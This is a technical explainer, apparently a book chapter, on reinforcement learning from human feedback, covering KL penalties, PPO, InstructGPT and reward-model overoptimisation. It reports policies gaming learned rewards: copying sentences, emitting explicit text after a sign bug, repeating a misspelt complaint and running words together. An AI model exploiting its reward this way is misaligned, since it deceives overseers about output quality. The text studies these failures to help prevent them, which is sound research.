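Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to ones written by people, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even more. The reason was that the policy copied whole sentences from the text, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, although nothing in its design encouraged this.

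Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 from each collection and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only claims that the text supported. GPT-2 without the training produced 6 accurate summaries in each collection. The imitating model produced 8 for Reddit and 19 for news, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation gave a model that copied much less and had the best ROUGE scores, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate.

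The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 copied occasionally, and its summaries were accurate when it did, so the reward favoured copying. But labellers also rejected accurate human summaries, which this does not explain. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that they wanted to work quickly, and that checking whether a sentence appears in the text is much faster than judging a paraphrase. The researchers thought the human summaries were better, but the labellers did prefer the copied ones, so a more accurate reward model would not have fixed the problem.

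The policy copied selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of the Reddit post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "okay". GPT-2 without training on human choices also skipped such openings, so the policy may not have learned this from those choices.

Böhm and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by using reinforcement learning only to choose sentences from an article. Their policies therefore could not drift into gibberish, as a policy that picks individual tokens can. One of their two systems showed readers the chosen sentences unchanged, and the other passed them to a separately trained network for rephrasing.

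On 30 articles, five people gave the first system's summaries an average rating of 2.52 out of 3. Two earlier systems trained on ROUGE received 2.27 and 1.66, although the lower-rated of the two had higher ROUGE scores. Part of the improvement may come from a bonus the researchers added by hand for choosing any of an article's first three sentences. The second system is a cleaner test because only the reward changed. Replacing ROUGE with the learned reward raised the average rating from 1.75 to 2.20 on 20 articles, while ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2. Böhm's rewards needed only 2,500 rated summaries, but Ziegler's policy had to learn to generate every token.

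### Online and offline collection

A reward model trained only on early comparisons can reward the wrong behavior later in training, as happened with Pong in 2017. For most summarization runs, Ziegler and colleagues therefore used online data collection, in which people judge the current policy's responses throughout training.

The schedule required three-quarters of the additional choices to be collected by halfway through training. The reward model trained once before policy training began and 19 more times afterwards. Each time, it started from the original GPT-2 and trained on all the choices collected so far.

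Online collection made no difference in the style tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy to an offline one trained on the same number of choices 71% of the time, according to the introduction to Ziegler's paper. Its results table gives 64%, and 65% for news articles. The offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. These figures are uncertain because most of the randomness came from differences between training runs, and human judgements were too expensive for many repeats. In the same table, a policy trained on 60,000 choices beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts, which is hard to explain except as noise.

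Online collection was also difficult to run. OpenAI said labellers had to return their choices within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. By the time the company supplying the labellers identified a careless one, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. A bug in any of the three linked processes stopped all of them. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, by collecting a large set of choices, training the reward model, freezing it while the policy trains, and then collecting choices on the new policy's responses.

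### How often people agreed

Several labellers and two of the researchers answered 100 questions from each of two tasks. The table shows how often two people picked the same response out of four.

| Who chose | Positive continuations | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

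Even the researchers, who had defined the tasks, disagreed on almost four questions in ten. The four responses were often about equally good, and a summary can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but repetitive. When judging summaries, labellers agreed with each other more often than with a researcher, which would be expected if many of them used copying as a shortcut. The margins of error were up to five percentage points, so the gap is at most weak evidence of this.

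In an earlier version, labellers had rated responses from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and careless ones could pass the quality checks by answering 7 or 8 every time. The ratings also drifted as the policy changed. Knox and Stone had suspected something similar of their trainers.

### The reversed sign

During one run, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this would probably have produced gibberish, because the reward includes the KL penalty and the policy would have earned points for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty still worked. The policy was now maximizing

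−r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The optimal policy under this objective is proportional to the reference probability times exp(−r/β). Such a policy produces fluent text of the kind people like least. Labellers were instructed to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon produced nothing else, even from innocent prompts. The team was asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues proposed letting any labeller stop a training run, as Toyota workers can stop an assembly line.

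As with Jaques's chemical formulas, the KL penalty gave little protection against a wrong reward, because offensive text can be perfectly natural language.

### The penalty since 2025

Researchers have since re-examined how to calculate the penalty, how strong to make it and whether to use one. In most of their experiments, they train models on mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer. The results may not carry over to human preferences, because a learned reward model is easier to exploit than an answer checker.

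Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two estimates of the divergence. The estimate from 2019 is log(π/ρ). A popular alternative, ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π), has the same average but is never negative and usually varies less. Researchers can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss that training minimizes.

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
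|---|---|---|
| log(π/ρ) | correct gradient on average, stable | gradient averages zero, often unstable |
| ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π) | wrong gradient, training collapses | wrong gradient, but stable |

An estimate can be right on average and still have the wrong gradient, because changing the weights also changes which responses the policy samples. Adding log(π/ρ) to the loss ignores that effect, and the remaining gradient averages to zero, so it adds only noise. The 2019 method gave the best results. With β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 6% higher on mathematics than with the other stable method, and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. For a Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%, respectively.

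GRPO, a widely used algorithm without a value network, uses the stable method with the wrong gradient as standard. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large Chinese model, corrects that method's gradient by reweighting each sampled token based on how much the policy has changed since producing it. According to the report, different subjects need penalties of different strengths, and results in mathematics can improve with a weak penalty or none.

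The penalty can also use the opposite direction of KL. The usual form, reverse KL, penalizes the policy for writing what the reference model seldom would. Forward KL, or KL(ρ ‖ π), penalizes it for no longer writing what the reference model often does. In the example with three responses, a policy that always chose B would have a reverse divergence of 1.24 and an infinite forward divergence. Reverse KL worked better for mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which suggests that forward KL keeps the answers too varied. *ARMOR* (2026) shows the drawback of reverse KL. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse divergence, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly, because the policy had stopped using some of the reference model's ways of reasoning.

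A weak penalty can make responses less diverse. The optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model does, but in the example, β = 0.5 already puts 99% on a single response. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward that is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise, and a network that can't represent the optimal policy exactly. With a small β, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the reference model, so training favours a policy that repeats a few valid answers. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that diversity keeps falling without a penalty. A penalty preserves diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy. This trade-off is worthwhile if the original model is already capable, but the penalty holds back a weak one.

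Strong penalties have a drawback in longer runs too. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a β of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but left accuracy well below that of the paper's proposed method, which varies the prompts instead. *expo* (2026) revives automatic adjustment of β. The 2019 controller adjusted β to hold the policy near a fixed distance from the reference model, whereas the one in *expo* weakens the penalty when the policy gets most answers wrong and strengthens it when most are right.

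Several recent systems have dropped the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) removed it from training on mathematics, science, code and tool use "to accelerate RL improvement". In *Lecture 10*, Lambert says that Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, uses neither a penalty nor a reference model. When his group trained agents to operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group left it out of the final version. He argues that the main danger in long tasks is now a different kind of drift, in which the software that generates responses and the software that trains the network can assign different probabilities to the same token, partly because the weights have changed since the response was generated. GLM-5's training ignores tokens for which the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two.

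A KL penalty can still help with this second problem. When Shah and colleagues trained a policy on responses from versions of itself that were 5 to 20 updates old, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either of the two sound methods.

Even without the penalty, reinforcement learning partly limits how far the policy moves from the original model. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which many policies could solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the original. The policy learns from its own responses, so each update mostly shifts probability among responses it was already likely to write. In those experiments, how far a model had moved from the original, measured on the new task, predicted almost exactly how much it forgot of its earlier skills.

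## 2020–2022: PPO and larger reward models for summaries and instructions

The labellers in the 2019 experiments had rewarded copying, and collecting their choices during training had been hard to manage. A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), including several of the same OpenAI researchers, tried Reddit summaries again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used larger models, worked closely with the people who judged the summaries, and began reinforcement learning from a model that could already write summaries. In 2022 OpenAI applied the same procedure to instructions of all kinds, and the procedure became the standard way to train language models on human preferences.

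### Three stages

1. Supervised fine-tuning: people write good responses to a set of prompts, and a pretrained model learns to imitate them one token at a time.
2. Reward modelling: the fine-tuned model writes several responses to each prompt, people say which they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning: the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, and PPO trains it to earn high scores from the reward model. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference model for the KL penalty.

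Each stage does a job that was simple in a toy environment. Random moves are a good enough start in Gridworld, but even a pretrained language model may not produce responses worth comparing. When OpenAI asked GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, for a short story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced a list of more requests for stories. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to attempt the task. The reward model replaces the line of code that gives a Mountain Car agent −1 for every step, and PPO replaces the table of values that dynamic programming fills in. The environment is just a collection of prompts, which supply the starting states.

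### One PPO update on text

For each batch of prompts, training goes through these steps:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt, and the program records the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. The reference model gives its own probability for each token, and the program charges the token its share of the KL penalty, β log(π/ρ).
4. The program adds the score to the reward for the last token.
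5. A value network predicts the reward still to come at each point in the response, and the program uses the predictions to estimate each token's advantage.
6. PPO updates the policy, and the value network trains on the rewards that actually followed.

Suppose a response has four tokens, with log-probability ratios of 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.0. β is 0.1, and the reward model gives the response a score of 1.2. The first token gets a reward of −0.1 × 0.2 = −0.02. The second gets a reward of 0.01 because the policy was less likely to write it than the reference model was. The return at each token is its reward plus all later rewards, without discounting.

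| Token | Log-probability ratio | Reward | Return | Return predicted before the token | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.30 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The returns are almost equal because each token's return includes the full score, and only the small KL penalties differ. The returns therefore don't show which token made the response good or bad. That information has to come from the value network. Its predictions in the table are invented for the example.

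Subtracting the prediction from the return, as Nguyen and colleagues did for translation, gives advantages of 0.14, −0.14, 0.25 and 0.20. This estimate is noisy, because the return also depends on everything the policy happened to write afterwards. Another way is to look only one token ahead and see how the prediction V changes:

δₜ = rewardₜ + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

After the last token nothing more can follow, so V is 0. The four results are 0.28, −0.39, 0.05 and 0.20. They are less noisy but depend heavily on the value network being right. *Generalized advantage estimation* mixes the two, working backwards from the last token:

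Aₜ = δₜ + λ Aₜ₊₁

This gives the first estimate when λ = 1 and the second when λ = 0. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95, which produces the advantages in the table. The second token has a negative advantage even though the response did better than the value network expected at the start, because the prediction fell from 1.30 to 0.90 when that token appeared. With λ = 0.95, the weight of the last δ halves about every 14 tokens going back from the end. It is still 9% at the first token of a 48-token summary, but practically zero at the first token of a 500-token answer, whose advantage therefore depends on the value network's predictions.

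The policy update uses a different ratio, q, which is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

min( q A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) A )

where clip replaces any q outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. Generating text is expensive, so the program uses each batch several times, four in Stiennon's case. At the start q is 1 for every token, and the update is an ordinary policy gradient. Suppose the third token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote it. Its advantage is positive, so training raises its probability, but above 0.36 q exceeds 1.2 and the token contributes no further gradient. For the second token, the push stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If updates for other tokens have meanwhile lowered the third token's probability to 0.20, the minimum selects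 the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move too far, but it is not a hard limit.

### Four models in memory

This update uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Four models of that size would need 560 gigabytes, plus memory for the gradients and running averages of the two networks being trained.

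The policy and the value network can share most of their weights, which reduces the number of large models to three. Stiennon and colleagues kept them separate because early updates to the value predictions could otherwise damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. They started the value network as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions were already informed. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt this system with openly available models. For their largest policy, with 6.9 billion weights, they moved the reference model and the reward model from the graphics processors' memory to the computer's main memory.

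### Summaries and closer work with labellers

Stiennon and colleagues replaced online collection with the large batches that Ziegler had recommended. They paid labellers by the hour, which gave them less reason to hurry. Before seeing a post, a labeller read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who knew the post might miss. The labeller then used a nine-point scale to record which of two summaries was better and how confident they were in that choice. The researchers answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements in video calls, and dismissed the weakest labellers.

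Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, where guessing would give 50%. In 2019, labellers had agreed with researchers about summaries far less often than the researchers agreed among themselves. Combining the votes of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on part of the training data, but the team usually collected one vote per comparison to cover more summaries. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model.

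The team kept Reddit posts whose own summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, and collected about 65,000 comparisons. It trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. They preferred the larger policy's summaries about 70% of the time. The policies wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered that figure to 65%. Length explained about a third of the larger policy's lead over an imitating model of the same size.

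Results on news articles partly clarified the 2019 dispute about copying. Labellers again preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. This time the researchers checked the judgements themselves and mostly agreed, so the human summaries in that dataset may have been part of the problem. On Reddit posts, simple copying did poorly.

The reward model could detect the kind of error in Böhm's boxing example. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-weight reward model gave the original a higher score 97% of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and when an edit shortened the summary, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's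 accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8.

Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. The team lacked the resources to have people put the same effort into writing summaries for a model to imitate, so the experiment does not show that comparisons were the better use of the labellers' time.

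### Rankings and instructions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the three stages to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who asked for things such as stories, ideas, answers and rewritten text. The first stage used about 13,000 prompts with responses for the model to imitate, and the second used 33,000 prompts with ranked responses. The third used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking.

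Instead of two responses, a contractor saw between four and nine and put them in order. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The comparisons overlap heavily, since each response takes part in K − 1 of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They therefore kept all the comparisons for a prompt together in one update and averaged the Bradley-Terry penalty over them:

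loss = −[ 2 / (K(K − 1)) ] Σ log P(higher-ranked response preferred to lower-ranked one)

If four responses, from best to worst, have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, the six gaps between them are 1, 1.5, 2, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The penalties are 0.31, 0.20, 0.13, 0.47, 0.31 and 0.47, and the loss is their average, 0.32. Averaging keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The network also scores each response once instead of once per comparison, which saves computation.

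The reward model had 6 billion weights even when the policy had 175 billion. Larger reward models could be unstable to train, which made them poor starting points for the value network.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples of the desired behaviour. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that result, because InstructGPT had also learned to imitate human responses and GPT-3 had not. Labellers liked the policies trained with PPO most, followed by models trained only to imitate human responses, GPT-3 with a good prompt and plain GPT-3. People who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the policies had not just learned the tastes of particular labellers.

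On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still tended to accept false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged too much, which Ouyang and colleagues suspected came from telling labellers to reward humility.

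### Keeping old abilities

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some tests of reading comprehension and at translating from French. Ouyang and colleagues responded by mixing ordinary pretraining into the PPO updates. The policy then maximizes

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + c E[ log π(pretraining text) ]

where ρ is the reference model and c sets the weight of the added term. The mixture reduced the losses on every test without making labellers like the responses much less, although reading comprehension and translation still lagged behind GPT-3. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the lost abilities. This is probably because the penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on responses to the training prompts, and so gives little protection to abilities those prompts do not use.

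Training the largest policy this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640, so the two stages after pretraining together used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining did.

### Fresh feedback every week

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes conversational assistants with up to 52 billion weights, trained at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to respond as it would if a prompt with sample conversations came first, rather than fine-tuning it on human-written responses. They used a β of only 0.001. The KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 from the reward, and the researchers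 thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

The researchers revived online collection of comparisons, at a slower pace than in 2019. For about five weeks, crowdworkers talked to the latest policies and chose between two responses at each turn. Roughly once a week, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. They kept several versions in use at once because reinforcement learning makes a single policy's responses less varied.

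As policies improve, their responses also become harder to tell apart. Bai's final reward model predicted 74% of people's choices between responses from the initial model, but only 67% between responses from the refreshed policies.

To test whether fresh feedback helped, the researchers trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the initial model. The other was an equal mixture of comparisons from the initial model, comparisons between responses that an early reward model had picked from a larger set, and comparisons from the refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The test does not separate the effects of refreshing the policy and picking out good responses, and the researchers thought the crowdworkers had probably improved over the project. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds of feedback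 as effective but expensive and slow.

Anthropic's method of collecting feedback on harmful requests caused a different problem. Crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful of two responses to explore the model's weaknesses. From these choices, the model could learn what to avoid but little about how to answer thoughtfully. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

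Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic found that reinforcement learning did not make its larger models lose abilities. It lowered small models' scores on standard language tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion weights improved when the prompt contained no examples and did about as well as before when it contained some. Anthropic got these results without mixing in pretraining data. The two companies used different tests, models and prompts, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

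### What mattered in the code

PPO had a reputation for being unstable and sensitive to its settings. The difficulty came partly from programming choices that papers seldom described. Huang and colleagues listed 25 of these choices while reproducing Stiennon's summarization work with Pythia, a family of open language models.

Programs pad short responses to a common length, and many use the end-of-text token as padding. Training ignores padding, so in these programs it also ignores the token that ends the response, and the model never learns to stop. The reward model learns to score a response only at the end-of-text token, and its outputs at other positions are meaningless and almost always negative. A response that reaches the length limit without ending therefore has no valid score, and the program gives it −1.

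That fixed score discourages unfinished responses only if finished ones usually score higher. The program first shifts the scores so that human-written summaries average 0, but a policy whose finished summaries score −3 would still get a higher score by leaving them unfinished.

Another detail is dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same network gives the same token a slightly different probability each time, so PPO's ratio q differs from 1 even before any update. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, had also found that training often diverged with it on.

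Dividing rewards by their standard deviation produced summaries that did worse in comparisons, but these summaries were also shorter. At equal lengths, summaries produced with and without this scaling did about equally well.

With these details in place, GPT-3.5 preferred the 6.9-billion-weight policy's summaries to human-written ones in nearly 80% of comparisons. GPT-3.5 tended to favour longer summaries, but the policy beat the imitating model at every length. Two of the four runs with 1-billion-weight models failed despite using the same code. They got high rewards by running words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time.

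The researchers also checked which tokens training had changed in the 1-billion-weight models. Most tokens in the trained policy's summaries were still the ones the pretrained model rated most likely. They differed mainly at the beginning and the end, where the policy had learned how to open a summary and when to stop. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning on text mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining.

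### Masking unlikely tokens

Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that having tens of thousands of tokens to choose from was a main cause of PPO's instability, so they designed NLPO, a version of PPO that prevents the policy from sampling unlikely tokens during training.

At each step, NLPO keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold, usually 0.9. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. The first three add up to 0.95, so NLPO sets the last two to zero and rescales the others to 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. A periodically updated copy of the policy determines which tokens to keep, so the mask reflects what the policy has recently learned. The KL penalty, by contrast, keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

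NLPO had only a small advantage over PPO in training a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively. It reached a sentiment score of 0.611, against 0.602 for PPO, with equally natural text. Stricter masks lowered NLPO's score to 0.588 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.579 at 0.1. When both methods started from a fine-tuned model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 0.626 to 0.620. Across seven tasks, however, NLPO after fine-tuning usually did better than PPO after fine-tuning, in both human ratings and automatic scores.

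NLPO still needed the KL penalty despite its mask. Without the penalty, its sentiment score jumped to 0.858, but the text became much less natural. Masking also prevents the policy from learning to use the masked tokens, because it never samples them. If the starting model has learned little about a task, the mask may remove tokens that the task requires.

Ramamurthy and colleagues also argued for a discount factor of 0.95, which gives early tokens less credit for the final score. With a factor of 1, PPO's text was less natural but its sentiment score was higher, at 0.651, so the policy may simply have moved further from the original model. Stiennon and Huang both used a discount factor of 1.

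### PPO with reward models in 2025 and 2026

PPO is still a common choice for training on human preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a canonical method for RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) associates PPO with alignment, and associates GRPO, which has no value network, with training models to reason. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes both as widely used in reasoning models and notes that PPO's value network requires memory and computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* adds that the value network's task, predicting the final reward from a partial response, is very hard, and that a wrong prediction can push the policy in the wrong direction.

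At the other end of the scale, developers want models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, but often avoid PPO because they consider it unstable at that size. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, investigated why. They trained five models with 70 to 410 million weights on children's stories, news articles and encyclopedia text, which made fifteen combinations, and found three causes of failure:

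- To save memory, they trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, instead of the whole model. Some versions of a popular software library marked the adapters as fixed without any warning, so training ran normally but changed nothing. Merging the old adapter into the model and attaching a new one solved this.
- A compact number format called bfloat16 was too coarse. Near −10, for example, it can represent log-probabilities only in steps of 0.0625, so a 2% change in a token's probability either disappears or becomes a 6% change. In the smallest models, some ratios exceeded a million during the first updates. The researchers switched to a more precise format.
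- Extreme rewards sometimes pushed the policy into incoherent text. The researchers limited the rewards, skipped batches in which the average ratio exceeded 5, and restored the previous weights whenever an update produced invalid numbers.

With these changes, all fifteen runs finished. Three policies scored significantly higher than the fine-tuned models they started from, and one scored significantly lower. The three that improved started from models that were already fluent, meaning that on average they were no more uncertain about the next token than if they were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Fluency was not enough by itself. On news articles, three of the five models were this fluent, but none of the five improved.

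Haque and colleagues suggest that the reward also has to distinguish good responses from bad ones. A program, rather than people, produced their comparisons. It used real text as the preferred response and created the rejected one by cutting the text short, shuffling its sentences or substituting text from another example. They used the reward model trained on these pairs both to run PPO and to measure the improvement, so the experiment shows that PPO can run stably in very small models but not that people would prefer the results.

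## 2020–2026: What happens when a policy exploits its reward model

In two of Huang's runs with small models, the policy earned high rewards by running words together without spaces. The comparisons used to train the reward model presumably contained hardly any text like that, so its scores for such text were unreliable, and the policy found outputs whose scores were far too high. Researchers call it reward overoptimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

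Learned rewards had gone wrong before, producing loops of positive reward in Knox and Stone's grid and endless rallies in Pong. But a trainer can give feedback on most of a grid's 120 combinations of cell and move in a single session. The 65,000 comparisons collected for the 2020 summarization work covered at most 130,000 summaries. A single prompt has about 10¹¹² possible 24-token continuations, so the reward model has to extrapolate for almost everything the policy writes.

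Training makes the policy more likely to produce responses that score well, and a response can score well because it is good or because the reward model scores it too highly. Suppose that quality and error vary independently among the responses to a prompt, each following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the score is their sum. A response drawn at random has an average error of zero. The highest-scoring of ten responses has an average score of 2.18, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 has an average score of 4.58. In both cases, half of the score is error on average. Searching through more responses still finds better ones in this example, but with real reward models, quality eventually falls.

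### Human preference rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the posters' own. Policies that moved slightly away from the reference model wrote better summaries than it did. For policies that moved further, the reward model predicted more improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually, the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

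The policy with the largest KL divergence, about 250, summarized unrelated posts with nearly the same misspelt complaint, in which somebody had stubbornly postponed something and the writer begged for help. Requests for advice are common on Reddit, so the complaint may exaggerate features that the reward model had correctly associated with good summaries.

ROUGE, the older measure of word overlap, was easier to exploit. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest score, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitating model. Its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from policies trained with human feedback, while the reward models agreed with labellers on 62%.

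### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing such curves precisely takes more human judgements than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained policies to earn high scores from a small model and used the large one to measure how good the responses were.

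They compared two ways of exploiting a reward model. One was PPO. The other, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the policy's weights alone. The program generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original policy follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 the divergence is 5.9, and for n = 60,000 it is 10.0.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the average true reward of the original policy to zero. The true reward then followed a simple law for each method:

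best-of-n sampling: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly exploitation reduces it. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying various shapes. They chose the first using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit alone, since trying many shapes could have produced one by luck. The second formula can't hold at the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

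This example applies the law for reinforcement learning with invented values, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at log d = a/b − 1 = 2, which gives d = 7.4 and a divergence of 55. The last column shows a reward model that is slightly harder to exploit, with b = 0.18.

| KL divergence | d | True reward, b = 0.20 | True reward, b = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
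| 10 | 3.2 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.39 | 1.86 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.99 | 1.74 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 0.02 | 1.22 |

Lowering b by a tenth raises the best achievable reward by a quarter and almost doubles the divergence at which training should stop. Past the peak, the reward falls more slowly than it rose, and whatever the coefficients, the policy loses its whole gain only when the divergence is 7.4 times as large as at the peak. The small reward model's own score keeps growing roughly in proportion to d, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

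Best-of-n sampling gains more reward per unit of KL divergence than reinforcement learning does. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, its true reward peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in many ways unrelated to the reward, and all of them add to the divergence, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. At equal scores from the small reward model, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward.

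### What size and data change

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, *b* fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while *a* hardly changed. Researchers can therefore predict the best result from a reward model before training a policy on it.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even the larger reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times brought no improvement, while using four times as much data helped a lot. The effect of data was less regular than that of size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never gave an explicit law for it. Such a law would help a team budgeting for human labels estimate how far it can train a policy on a given number of them.

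Making the policy larger did not make it exploit the reward model any faster. A policy with 6 billion weights started from better responses and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

All of these networks came from the GPT-3 family, so the small reward models may resemble the large one in ways they would not resemble people. The set-up also leaves out the errors people make. If labellers prefer a response that only looks good, a reward model trained on their choices is wrong even when it predicts those choices perfectly.

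### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

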